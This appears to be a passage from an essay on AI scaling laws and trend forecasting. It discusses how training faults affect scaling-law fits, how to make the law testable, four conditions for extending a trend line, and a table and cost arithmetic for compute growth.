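A scaling law may need revision even when a fault in training explains why results depart from it. The long warmup in the 2020 experiments was a training fault, but it affected the runs that the researchers had used to fit their formulas, so correcting it changed their rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

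OpenAI's flat losses before 2026 show how long the uncertainty can last. If the company had problems with its training and then fixed them, Kaplan's approach would have led to the right conclusion. But for about two years, an outsider couldn't have told an undiscovered fault from a real limit.

Developers could make the scaling law easier to test by recording a forecast before each large run, with a range of error and a fixed estimate of the irreducible loss. They could also say how long they would look for a fault before counting a miss against the law. The strongest evidence against it would be if several companies tuned their models carefully at every size and found that the larger ones fell further and further behind the forecast. Until someone specifies what result would count as failure, people who are confident that the law will hold are partly choosing not to give it up.

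### Conditions for extending a line

Readers can check four things about a trend line in a forecast. The first is whether researchers controlled the input, as they do when they measure loss against compute. If the line is plotted against the date, nobody controls the causes behind it, and its slope can shift when any of them changes.

Knowing the mechanism behind a trend also helps, because it often shows where the trend will end. For decades, chip makers could raise clock speeds without producing too much heat because smaller transistors needed lower voltages. In the mid-2000s voltages stopped falling fast enough, and clock speeds levelled off near 4 billion cycles a second. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing because it didn't depend on voltage in the same way. Someone who knew only the two graphs would have had no reason to expect clock speeds to level off first.

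Extending a trend line is also more reasonable when someone has measured the quantity's floor or ceiling. Without that measurement, a curve that fits the data closely can still predict an impossible result, such as an infinite population or a score above 100%. Even an estimate of the limit with a wide margin of error is useful, because it shows how soon the curve could flatten.

The inputs must also be able to keep growing for as long as the forecast lasts. The table applies all four conditions to trends discussed so far.

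| Trend | Controlled input? | Known mechanism? | Known limit? | Can the inputs keep growing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against compute | Yes | Only partly | Rough estimates | Yes, at rising cost |
| Time horizon against date | No | Only guesses | None | Depends on RL training and spending |
| Largest training run against date, in 2018 | No | Yes, mainly spending | Budgets | Not at that rate |
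| World population, in 1960 | No | A partial guess | Birth rates, which the formula ignored | No |

The trend in loss against compute best meets the conditions, but only for a fixed method of training, and this doesn't justify using it to forecast ability or dates. METR's line fails more of the conditions, so the case for extending it rests almost entirely on its past. That doesn't mean it is about to bend, but a forecaster should extend it less far, give a wide range and watch for changes in its slope.

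How quickly inputs must grow depends on the length of the forecast. Suppose a developer wants a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and better data and algorithms double the value of each operation every year. With a constant compute budget, the increase takes ten years. If the developer also doubles its compute each year, it takes five, and at constant prices a $1 billion training run becomes a $32 billion one. If efficiency gains stopped, the same thousandfold increase would cost $1 trillion.
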